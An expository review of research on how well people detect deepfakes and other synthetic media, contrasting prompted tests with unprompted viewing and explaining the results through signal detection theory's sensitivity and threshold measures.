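# How well people detect synthetic media when they are not looking for it

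## What detection tests measure and how ordinary viewing differs

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or substantially altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a synthetic video, image or recording of a real or invented person doing or saying something they never did or said. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) traces the word to a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who posted home-made examples in 2017. The tools have since become cheap and easy to use, and people use them for fraud, impersonation and disinformation as well as entertainment and teaching.

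Software can detect some synthetic media, but it tends to be less accurate on output from generators absent from its training data, and few people have a detector at hand when they open a video. Researchers have therefore measured how well people do unaided. The large majority of this research tests prompted detection, in which participants judge authenticity after being asked to or after being told that fakes may be present. Daily life mostly calls for unprompted detection, which means suspecting that something is synthetic when nobody has raised the question. How far the prompted results apply to unprompted detection depends on what the tests measure.

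### The standard test

Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used the usual design in *What I See is What I Hear*. They tested 80 people in person, 31 hearing and 49 deaf, hard of hearing or using cochlear implants. Each participant watched 30 short clips of people talking to camera, 15 genuine and 15 manipulated, in random order, and could replay them. After each clip, participants judged it real or fake, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their choice. The researchers had cropped every clip to the speaker's face, evened out the loudness and removed fakes with obvious faults such as flicker or visible blending edges.

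Other studies vary the details, but their participants also know that they are looking for fakes, about half the items are fake, time is generous, and each item is shown on its own. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,203 students 200 faces each, half of them made by StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. They locked the response keys for the first three seconds to stop students from clicking straight through. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online listening game in which each voice clip had a 50% chance of being fake. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked and saw the correct answer after every round.

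In ordinary viewing, nobody asks people to look for fakes. Someone watching a politician's speech is paying attention to the speech, or to very little, and may never consider whether a camera recorded it. People also have no reason to expect half of what they see to be fake. A participant who understands the test can sensibly answer "fake" on slight evidence, but someone who did the same while scrolling through friends' holiday pictures would usually be wrong. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a crowdsourced video test with the same artificial balance, lists among its limitations that balanced pools do not reflect real-world prevalence and that results may differ on social media. Time is also short in ordinary viewing. A clip in a feed may get a couple of seconds, and a person on the telephone has to judge the voice while answering it.

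The last condition, judging each item alone, can make detection harder or easier than it is in daily life. Outside the laboratory, a video arrives with an account name, a caption, other people's comments and sometimes a request. Pasternak and colleagues point out that such context can shape whether people believe a clip. A demand for an urgent bank transfer might arouse suspicion where the picture would not, while a trusted friend's name on the post might reduce it. A prompted score is therefore not strictly an upper limit on how well people detect synthetic media in daily life, even though the instruction to look and the unlimited time both favour the person taking the test.

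### Sensitivity and threshold

Two rates describe how people do on such a test. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that they call synthetic. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they call synthetic. When half the items are fake, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of genuine items that people accept as genuine. Accuracy therefore mixes up how well people can tell fakes from genuine items with how ready they are to say "fake".

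Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. It assumes that every item gives the viewer some amount of evidence of fakery. Genuine items give some too, since real videos also have odd lighting and stiff faces. Across many items the amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for genuine items and one for synthetic items, and the viewer says "fake" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two formulas recover the picture from the observed rates:

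d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and a d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell real items from fake ones. The decision threshold, c, is 0 when the viewer favors neither answer. It is positive when the viewer needs a lot of evidence before saying "fake" and negative when the viewer needs only a little.

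Suppose that two groups each judge 100 fakes and 100 genuine videos. The suspicious group calls 90 of the fakes fake, and 50 of the genuine videos as well. The trusting group calls 50 of the fakes fake and only 10 of the genuine videos. Since z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28, the results are:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious group | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
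| Trusting group | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

Both groups get 140 of 200 right and are equally good at telling fake footage from genuine, but the first group rejects half of the genuine footage and the second believes half of the fakes. Their scores are equal only because the test contains as many fakes as genuine items. Where fakes are rare, the trusting group would score far higher. A message that only makes people warier would move them from the second row towards the first without making them better at telling fake from genuine.

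Real groups differ in the same way. In a study by Pasternak and colleagues, hearing participants had a hit rate of 87.1% and a false alarm rate of 11.2% (d′ = 2.35, c = 0.04), while deaf and hard-of-hearing participants had rates of 82.5% and 29.7% (d′ = 1.47, c = −0.20). Accuracy was 88.0% for the hearing group and 76.4% for the deaf and hard-of-hearing group. The second group missed only slightly more deepfakes, and most of the gap came from genuine clips that it mistook for fakes, which the accuracy figures alone don't show.

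The students in the face test had the opposite bias, tending to call everything real. According to Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, they caught 31% of the synthetic faces and called 33% of the genuine ones fake. These rates give a c of about 0.47 and a d′ of roughly zero, meaning the students could not tell the faces apart. A separate sample of 1,901 students showed a modest ability to detect fake videos (d′ about 0.67), catching half of them with a false alarm rate of 25%. Reporting the two rates separately also matters for comparisons over time, since Müller and Choong found that listeners' accuracy on fake voices hardly changed between 2021 and 2026 while their accuracy on genuine ones fell.

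Studies define "false positive" differently, so readers need to check which meaning each one uses. Pasternak and colleagues use it for a genuine clip called fake. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues count "real" as the positive answer, so their false positive is a fake accepted as real. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) follows the same convention and reports a false positive rate of 26.68%. Somoray and colleagues use both meanings. Their table of measures defines a false positive as a genuine item called fake, but their account of a study on morphed faces uses the term for the opposite error. The terms "hit" and "false alarm", with synthetic items as the target, avoid this confusion.

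### The prompted benchmark

Writers on the subject most readily cite the average accuracy of 55.5% reported in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024). Guessing would give 50%. The meta-analysis statistically pools 137 effects, measured as accuracy scores, odds ratios or d′ values, from 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Accuracy results pooled | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
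|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every one of these intervals includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people do not perform significantly above chance. The intervals also make the ranking of the media uncertain. Audio scored highest, but on eight results and with an interval that runs from far below chance to very good. The odds ratios, pooled separately, were equivalent to 39% accuracy. The two summaries of the same literature fall on opposite sides of 50%, so neither is precise enough to quote to a decimal place. Experiments that gave people help, such as feedback training or AI support, averaged 65.1%.

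Detection accuracy also depends on which generator made the images, so "people are at chance" is a poor description of any particular test. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 524 people the same task with faces from five generators, one generator per participant. Before any training, accuracy on single images was about 57% for StyleGAN2, 65% for its successor StyleGAN3, 70% to 73% for GRAM-HD, 75% to 82% for images made through OpenAI's GPT-5, and 88% to 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model from 2024. The average across all five, about 72%, fits GRAM-HD well but is about 15 percentage points too high for StyleGAN2 and about as much too low for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Scores rose for four of the five generators when participants saw a genuine and a synthetic face side by side instead of a single image.

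Results for videos vary just as much. Compared with the pooled 57%, participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reached 76%, and the hearing group in the study by Pasternak and colleagues reached 88%. Some of the spread surely comes from the stimuli, since some sets of fakes are easier to detect than others. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 experiments on still faces alone, with 13,197 participants, and results still differed widely from study to study. The average was 56.1%, almost the same as Diel and colleagues found, but this time it was reliably above chance. Participants did better on genuine faces than on synthetic ones.

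Somoray and colleagues reviewed a similar literature but chose not to calculate an average. Their review covers 40 studies, from 30 publications up to December 2023, of deepfakes that imitate an existing person. The studies had between 19 and 11,088 participants. Some participants saw a single deepfake, while others saw 100 pairs of clips. Nineteen studies asked directly whether an item was fake, sometimes with "I don't know" as a third option. Thirteen used rating scales, such as 1 to 7 for how authentic a video seemed. One study weighted correct answers by confidence, so a correct answer given with 82% confidence earned 0.82 of a point. Another excluded "no idea" answers, 14% of the total, before calculating the score.

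Somoray and colleagues report average accuracies between 57.6% and 75.4% in studies that asked people directly whether footage was manipulated. When researchers asked indirect questions of people who did not know that any footage was manipulated, detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. In the study with the 0% rate, participants had to summarise the purpose of the research, and none of them mentioned manipulated video. The study with the 83.5% rate invited comments on video quality and counted remarks about visual faults in crude face swaps, although people can notice that a face looks blurred without suspecting that a computer put it there. For better face swaps, the rate was 44.4%.

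### From suspicion to action

Outside the laboratory, detecting a fake takes several steps. Suppose a short video shows a mayor announcing that a bridge will close. A viewer has to wonder whether the video is genuine, then notice a cue (a visible, audible or verbal sign), such as lips that lag behind the words. The viewer must then recognise the lag as a sign of AI rather than a bad connection, conclude that the video is fake, and act on that conclusion by checking the city's website, warning others, or at least not passing the video on. The order can vary, because noticing the lips may be what makes the viewer wonder. But a viewer who never doubts the video will not try to verify it or warn others that it is fake.

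A prompted test gives participants a reason to be suspicious, so a high score shows that people can find and interpret cues once they have a reason to search. These tests usually record only the participant's judgement. Pasternak and colleagues, for example, say that they did not measure the behaviour that may follow it.

Even people who know to look for fakes can miss the signs or misread them. In one study, when only the sound of a clip was fake, deaf participants called 41.2% of the clips fake, which was not statistically different from their response to genuine clips. Guo and colleagues found strange oval and diamond-shaped textures in the skin of StyleGAN3 faces, but these are hard to see at normal size and obvious only under magnification, so someone looking at a phone is unlikely to notice them. Viewers can also misinterpret the flaws they do see. Several studies in the review by Somoray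 and colleagues found that imperfections in authentic videos led people to call them fake.

Studies of unprompted detection also have to rely on what participants report noticing, which can differ from what they saw. Research on inattentional blindness, the failure to report a plainly visible thing while busy with something else, shows this difference. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 25,000 people in all. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared at the edge of the display. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told participants that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50%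 expected from guessing.

The same researchers also asked the question of people who had been shown no extra line, which gave a false alarm rate. In the fifth experiment, 7.2% of those people claimed to have noticed something, compared with 71% of the people who were shown a line. The decision threshold was 0.45, which indicates a clear bias towards answering "no". People may doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, or worry that a "yes" suggests they neglected the task. A coloured line is much simpler than a flaw in a synthetic face, so the effect may differ in size for deepfakes. Still, asking "Did you notice anything odd?" will probably undercount what viewers of a deepfake noticed, and the answers mean little without a comparison group that watched a genuine video and was asked the same question.

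Whether a piece of media is synthetic is a separate question from whether what it conveys is true. An AI voice can read out an accurate weather forecast, and a genuine photograph of a flood can circulate with the wrong year and town in the caption. Several of the studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed measured belief in the claim, for example by asking whether Barack Obama had really insulted Donald Trump, or how accurate it was that Kim Kardashian had said she manipulates people for money. A participant who follows the news might reject the claim without spotting anything wrong with the video, while another might think the video is fake and still believe that the person holds such views. In one of the reviewed studies, people doubted political videos whose message seemed out of character for the speaker, whether or not the footage was genuine. Doubting such messages is a sensible way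 to guard against falsehood, but it reflects knowledge of politicians more than the ability to detect synthetic media.

How people act on their judgements also has to be measured separately. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from 10 countries and treated credibility, emotion and the intention to share as separate outcomes. Deepfakes heightened viewers' emotions, while their effects on credibility and the intention to share depended on media literacy. However, an intention to share is only what participants say they would do, in an experiment where sharing has no consequences and no friend will see the post.

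## How often people suspect a fake video when nobody asks

To measure unprompted detection, researchers have to show people a fake video without saying it is fake, and then find out what they thought without suggesting that it was. If researchers ask whether anything seemed odd, people mention things unrelated to fakery, but if they ask whether someone had altered the video, they give people the idea. Researchers have tried both broad and narrow questions, as well as open questions and questions saved for the end.

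### One deepfake among five clips

For *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,093 people in the United Kingdom and excluded 13 who had already seen the deepfake used in the study. Everyone first watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise, so that all knew his face and way of speaking, and then five more clips of him. The control group (361 people) saw only genuine clips. The unwarned group (354) saw four of those clips and a deepfake by the visual effects artist Chris Ume, shown fourth. The warned group (365) saw the same clips as the unwarned group, but learned beforehand that at least one was a deepfake.

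After the last clip, the control and unwarned groups said whether they had found anything out of the ordinary. In the unwarned group, which had seen a deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of the control group, which had not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points lower in the unwarned group to about 6 points higher, so the deepfake may have had a small effect on the answers, but not a large one.

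Without the control group, the experiment would have seemed to show that a third of people notice a deepfake. The high control figure means that many viewers reported something odd for reasons other than fakery. A viewer might find a remark, a cut or Cruise's manner unusual in any of the five clips. If each genuine clip had an independent 8% chance of seeming odd, 34% of viewers would find at least one of the five odd.

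The question was also an imprecise measure of detection, because each person counted only once. Someone who found a genuine clip strange would answer yes whether or not they also noticed the deepfake. If most people who notice fakes would find something odd in any set of clips, adding a deepfake will hardly raise the total. Answers to a follow-up question suggest that this may have happened. People who had said yes were asked which clip or clips they meant, and in both groups they most often chose the second clip, which was genuine. In the unwarned group, however, the deepfake was the next most frequent choice, which Lewis and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that people detected it somewhat better than by guessing.

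Participants who had heard of deepfakes before the study were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, and the likelihood rose by 5.3 points for every ten years younger a participant was. But neither these participants nor younger ones reported something odd significantly more often when a deepfake was actually present. They had a lower threshold for reporting, with no sign that they were better at telling deepfakes from real videos.

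In the warned group, 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. This figure can't be compared directly with the 32.9%, because the two measure different things. To count as correct in the warned group, a participant had to get all five clips right. Someone who judged each clip independently and was right 74% of the time would do that in about 22% of attempts. Of the people who picked a single clip, 39.3% picked the deepfake, about twice what guessing would give. The warning therefore let people use some evidence, but it also produced false alarms. Another 45% of the group picked more than one clip, and so called at least one genuine video fake.

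### Open answers about presidential speeches

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) did not ask participants about oddities in the last of the five experiments in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. The 200 participants expected to see the kind of material that appears on social media, and they wrote down what came to mind after each of ten items. The items came from 32 short speeches, half of them genuine speeches by Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For the rest, the researchers wrote a speech, generated the president's voice with a text-to-speech program and altered his lips in real footage to match. Each item presented a speech as a video with sound, a silent video, an audio recording or a transcript.

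Three of the researchers then independently judged whether the writer of each answer suspected a fabrication, and the majority judgment was used. The table gives the resulting rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Form of the speech | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.21 | 1.56 |

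People voiced suspicion of about a third of the fake videos, more than five times the rate for genuine ones. With audio alone, they could barely distinguish fake from genuine. A transcript has no artificial face or voice, so readers could judge it only by whether the president would say such a thing. People suspected fakes about 10 percentage points more often in silent video than in transcripts, and 25 points more often in video with sound. How often they suspected genuine speeches did not vary reliably with the format. The extra suspicion of fake videos was therefore mostly a response to how the speaker looked and sounded.

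Groh and colleagues conclude that many people pay attention to authenticity without being asked, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the Tom Cruise clips. If viewers had noticed the Cruise deepfake as often as the fake presidents, and independently of the other clips, about half of the unwarned group would have reported something odd. One likely reason for the difference is the quality of the fakes. Groh and colleagues say the well-known Tom Cruise deepfakes on TikTok were made by visual effects artists, who combine AI with ordinary editing and trained look-alikes.

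The presidential experiment's set-up also encouraged suspicion. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters, which is more thought than most people give a post in a feed. Politicians making surprising statements probably invite more doubt than an actor chatting. Half of the items were fabricated, although in another of the team's experiments, changing that share did not significantly affect overall accuracy.

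Every participant also saw one obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses visibly change shape. Suspicion appeared in 86.5% of the answers about it, so an open question can pick up suspicion when the fault is glaring. This clip came first or last at random. Seeing it first raised the hit rate on the speeches by 7.4 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the false alarm rate by 6.3 points (p = 0.001). The reminder that fakes exist thus increased suspicion of genuine items almost as much as suspicion of fabricated ones.

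The published rates are not purely unprompted, because they combine people who saw the obvious fake first with people who saw it last. If half of the participants saw it first, and if seeing it first affected judgements of video as much as judgements of other forms of media, those who saw it last would have suspected about 29% of the fake videos and 3% of the genuine ones.

### How much of the loss comes from the threshold

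In its second experiment, the team used the same 32 speeches, among other videos, but this time asked 302 people whether each video was real or fake. Participants correctly identified 72% of the text-to-speech deepfakes and 86% of the genuine presidential videos.

| Question about the videos | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" or "fake"? (Experiment 2) | 72% | 14% | 1.66 | 0.25 |
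| What comes to mind? (Experiment 5) | 32.4% | 6% | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The hit rate was 40 percentage points lower when participants were not asked about authenticity. By the formulas in the previous section, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 1.01 with sensitivity held at 1.66 lowers the hit rate from 72% to 43%. Lowering sensitivity from 1.66 to 1.10 with the threshold held at 0.25 lowers it only from 72% to 62%. The higher threshold therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the drop. Participants who were not asked could still tell fake videos from genuine ones fairly well, but they rarely voiced a suspicion.

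The comparison is only an illustration, because it involves two separate groups of people, one choosing between two buttons and the other writing sentences for somebody else to interpret. In the open-answer experiment, c also reflects whether people thought a suspicion was worth writing down, as well as how much evidence they needed before suspecting a fake.

The same numbers also fit an account in which nobody's threshold changes. If the question of authenticity occurred to viewers in only 45% of viewings, and they then judged exactly as the prompted participants did, they would suspect 45% of 72%, or 32.4%, of the fake videos and 45% of 14%, or 6.3%, of the genuine ones. These rates almost exactly match the observed ones. The pooled rates would make viewers seem stricter and less sensitive, even though they judged as well as the prompted participants whenever they considered the question.

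Which of these accounts is right affects how to help viewers. People with a strict threshold already have in mind the question of whether a clip is fake, so they need stronger evidence, such as a clearer sign that it is synthetic. If the question never occurs to viewers, they need a reason to ask it, and for many of them the evidence already in the video would then be enough.

### Asking after the viewing

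Another approach is to let people watch without suspicion and ask about authenticity only afterwards. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) told 2,016 people in the United States that they would be judging communication styles. Each person watched two ten-second clips of strangers, rated features such as tone, gaze and likability, and guessed the speaker's age, gender and race. The researchers then revealed the deception, explained what deepfakes are and asked whether each clip had been real or fake.

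Participants were right about 51% of the time. They called 28% of the deepfakes (556 of 1,985) and 25% of the genuine clips (513 of 2,047) fake, which gives a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.63. Even after deepfakes had been explained to them, they accepted nearly three quarters of the fakes. The paper reports a correlation of 0.334 between guesses and truth, which would mean moderate detection, but the counts give 0.033.

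Lovato and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study in which prompted viewers scored 66% on clips from the same collection. The 15-point gap does not isolate the effect of prompting, because the studies differ in other ways. The earlier participants had come to a website to spot deepfakes, saw the clips in pairs and had judged at least ten pairs. Lovato's participants had to recall short clips that they had watched for another purpose, so forgetting may have reduced their accuracy.

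In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found much better detection with a similar delay. In 2023 they showed 365 people a seven-minute educational video about viruses. Depending on the group, the presenter's face, his voice, both or neither were synthetic. At the end, the researchers asked whether the video had been digitally altered.

| Version of the video | "Yes" | "I don't know" |
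|---|---|---|
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% | 28% |
| Synthetic face | 42% | 31% |
| Synthetic voice | 32% | 38% |
| Genuine | 14% | 39% |

If "I don't know" counts as not calling the video fake, d′ is about 1.2 for the version with both a synthetic face and a synthetic voice. We can infer little about polished deepfakes from this result, because these viewers had seven minutes instead of ten seconds and the fake was crude. The researchers had animated a small portrait and pasted it over the presenter's face. The answers about the genuine version are more widely useful. Only 47% of the people who saw it said that nobody had altered it.

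Rates of apparent suspicion of genuine footage varied: 34% when people could report anything odd in five clips, 25% after an explanation of deepfakes, 14% when they were asked about digital alteration, and 6% when they wrote whatever came to mind.

### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine has proposed an explanation, based on research into lying, for why people do not suspect deception. According to his truth-default theory, people believe messages passively, without weighing them up, and do not consider the possibility of deception unless something triggers suspicion. In *When to believe lies*, Levine argues that most communication is honest and that checking every message would be an unbearable burden. People who believe by default are usually right, though an occasional lie fools them. In *Automated Trust*, an essay on AI and misinformation, Levine (2026) applies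 the same reasoning to fact-checking, arguing that people do not consider whether information is true without a trigger.

Asking people whether someone is lying prompts them to consider the possibility. The hundreds of experiments in which people sort lies from truths, with an average accuracy of 54%, therefore cannot show their default tendency to believe what they are told. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example in which nobody prompts suspicion. Psychologists often have an assistant pose as a fellow participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero.

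The video experiments can test three predictions of the theory. Without a trigger, people should detect almost no fakes. A trigger should lead them to catch more fakes but also to reject more genuine items. Even after a trigger, most people should lean towards belief.

The evidence supports the prediction about triggers well. Hits rose from 32% with the open question to 72% with the direct one, and false alarms rose from 6% to 14%. Seeing the obvious deepfake first also raised both. Groh's prompted viewers and Lovato's participants after the debriefing had positive thresholds, meaning they leaned towards belief. However, the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants described in the previous section leaned slightly towards "fake".

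The prediction of near-zero detection fits the Tom Cruise experiment but not the presidential one, where people spontaneously suspected a third of the fake videos. Levine could reply that the videos contained their own triggers, such as badly matched lips or an unlikely statement. This is plausible, since many people remarked on the man with the changing face. But if any suspicion counts as proof of a trigger, no result could contradict the theory. Researchers could test it fairly by specifying in advance which features of a video should trigger doubt and then varying them.

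Deepfakes also differ from the lies Levine studied. Averted eyes, fidgeting and similar behavior reveal almost nothing about whether a person is lying, so they seldom give good reason for suspicion. A synthetic video can contain faults that genuine footage rarely has, and those faults can prompt suspicion as well as confirm it. As generators improve and these faults become rarer, deepfakes should become more like ordinary lies in this respect, and the prediction of near-zero detection should fit them better.

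Levine argues that outside the laboratory, people mostly catch lies by considering motives, plausibility and known facts. A case from Sudan fits this description, although it involved a voice recording rather than a video. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a fake recording in which the Sudanese general al-Burhan appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that only 10.3% of the comments on the post raised the use of AI. Commenters generally distrusted the post, but mostly because its story clashed with their political views. Some accepted the recording as genuine but rejected the presenter's account of it. Only a minority of listeners comment, so the 10.3% figure is not the share of listeners who suspected AI.

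Even on OpenAI's Sora app, where AI generates the videos, some users describe mistaking clips for real footage. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one whose comment ends "Then I realized it was AI." Such comments illustrate the default assumption that a video is real, but they don't show how often people make it.

Some researchers doubt that people believe by default online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis in which more than 190,000 participants rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But measuring these errors requires people to judge items, and in Levine's theory a request for a judgement is a trigger that can make people stop believing by default. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against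 a universal lean towards belief when people are judging, but it doesn't show how they respond when nobody has asked them to judge.

A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people use whatever information they have, as in Bayesian reasoning. A viewer who expects few fakes would therefore need strong evidence to suspect one, which is equivalent to having a strict threshold. Truth-default theory fits better with the explanation that, in more than half of viewings, people never consider whether the video is fake. Both explanations reproduce the results of the presidential experiment, so it cannot decide between them. Levine and Street likewise note in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories make many of the same predictions about behavior despite proposing very different mental processes.

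### Suspicions that people do not mention

The inattentional blindness experiments in the previous section suggest that open-ended questions can miss some of what people notice. A person who is asked what comes to mind after a speech by Donald Trump may suspect a fake but still write about Trump. If many people do this, the 32.4% figure is too low, and the high threshold partly reflects reluctance to mention a suspicion.

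Coding the answers introduces further errors, both overcounting and undercounting suspicion. Two of the three readers each found suspicion in 11% of the answers, while the third found it in 22%. They agreed most on videos and least on transcripts, where it is hard to tell doubt about a quotation from doubt about a policy. The answer "I'm not sure this is a real statement made by Trump" counted as suspicion, although its writer may not have been thinking of synthetic media.

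Wegmann and colleagues also had viewers rate how accurate, authentic and believable the message in the virus video was. The genuine version scored 6.18 out of 7 and the version with a synthetic face and voice scored 5.64, a small but reliable difference. Viewers may have sensed that something was wrong without saying so. However, in another experiment, the researchers found that a ghosting effect on genuine footage also lowered these ratings, so people may rate a video lower because it looks bad, without suspecting that it is fake.

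Other experiments suggest that people rarely have unspoken suspicions about a good fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor as a local official who admits to taking a bribe, then made a deepfake of the same scene by swapping in another face. Among people who received no warning, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake judged the official guilty based on the video, compared with 89.7% of those who saw the genuine version. In a second scenario, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and the figures were 87.5% for an AI-generated version and 83.3% for the genuine one.

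Any suspicions viewers kept to themselves did not stop them from relying on the fakes. However, both characters were fictional, so viewers had little else to go on, and each group had only 37 to 60 people. Clark and Lewandowsky also asked viewers directly whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Among viewers who were not warned, the deepfake of the official scored 0.27 and the genuine video 0.33. Both scores are close to the middle of the scale, labeled "impossible to say", so even the answers to a direct question did not show that viewers could tell the two apart.

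The Lovato survey supports the same conclusion, because participants who had silently doubted a clip could have said so after the debriefing. Physiological measurements have not revealed hidden detection either. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* reports no consistent difference between real and fake videos in the brain activity or eye movements of 24 viewers. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a weak signal.

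A better test would combine the methods by asking viewers to write whatever came to mind about a video, then asking whether they had wondered if it was real before the researcher raised the matter. Another group would do the same after watching a genuine version. The first answer would undercount suspicion, and the second would probably overcount it, since asking people about doubt can create some in hindsight. The true rate should lie between the two.

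### Videos from newer generators

The fakes in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most are altered footage of a real person. Since then, programs such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora have become able to generate whole scenes from written descriptions. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people spontaneously suspect such videos, with a comparison group watching genuine ones. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a September 2026 review, found only two eye-tracking studies of synthetic video, and viewers in both had to classify what they saw. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) matched clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney with human-made footage on the same topics, but its 1,058 participants also had to classify each clip.

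Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, came closest to measuring how often people suspect a fake video unprompted. They tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips of animals, food, sports and physics demonstrations, half of them made with Veo 3.1. In the first part, participants watched as they normally would online and described each clip in a sentence. In the second, they tried to identify the AI-generated clips in a new set and judged 66.4% of the clips correctly.

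During ordinary viewing, people's eyes moved in much the same way over real and generated clips. Once they were looking for AI, they scanned the generated clips more widely and rested for less time on each point. In one clip, a burning stick popped a balloon while a single stick elsewhere in the picture turned into two. People who were just watching looked at the balloon, but those searching for AI spread their attention and looked more at the stick that became two.

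This suggests that a question about authenticity leads people to look where there is evidence to find, as well as changing their threshold for calling a video fake. The change in where they look could explain why sensitivity was also lower in the unprompted presidential experiment. Shi and colleagues analyzed eye movements but did not report how many of the one-sentence descriptions mentioned AI, so their experiment gives no rate of unprompted suspicion.

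Newer fakes are also harder to spot when viewers do look for them. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to classify real clips and clips from Veo 3 and two other generators. Participants recognized 79% of the AI videos animated from a still image but only 43% of those made from text alone, and they mistook 36% of the real footage for AI. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2 for text-to-video clips, compared with 1.66 for the prompted viewers of the fake presidents. If people considered authenticity in 45% of viewings, as they may have in the presidential experiment, they would suspect about 19% of these text-to-video clips and 16% of the real ones.

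## What rarity, haste, distraction and poor video quality do to detection

Even people who are looking for fakes miss more of them when conditions are poor. Prompted tests usually have clear footage, plenty of time, a single task and frequent fakes, and a feed may have none of these. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, removed these advantages one at a time to measure how much each one helped detection.

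### One change at a time

The researchers recruited 180 people in the United States for each of five versions of a detection task. Participants knew they had to sort real videos from deepfakes. They watched five sample deepfakes before starting and learned after every answer whether it was right. The clips were silent and showed one face for up to 12 seconds. The researchers had removed crude fakes that nobody would plausibly share, along with any that looked identical to the original footage, so every remaining fake had some visible sign of manipulation.

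In the baseline version, half of the clips were fake and participants could take as long as they liked. Each other version changed one thing. The table shows the published results, with accuracy calculated from the two rates.

| Version | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 28.1% | 73% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Only 20% of clips fake | 54.8% | 16% | 78% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
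| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 69% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Compressed video | 65.5% | 40% | 63% | about 0.7 | −0.08 |
| Counting task | 67.4% | 31% | 68% | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The d′ for compressed video is calculated here from the hit and false alarm rates because the value in the paper's appendix, 4.57, must be a misprint. Nobody with that sensitivity would call 40% of genuine clips fake.

Rarity reduced the hit rate the most but had no significant effect on sensitivity. Participants who saw few fakes wanted more evidence before calling anything fake, so they caught fewer fakes but also mislabelled fewer genuine clips. They missed almost half of the fakes, yet their overall accuracy was the highest of the five groups. Calling every clip real would have been slightly more accurate, at 80%.

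A higher threshold is a sensible response to rarity if the aim is to be right as often as possible. In the bell-curve model from the first section, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

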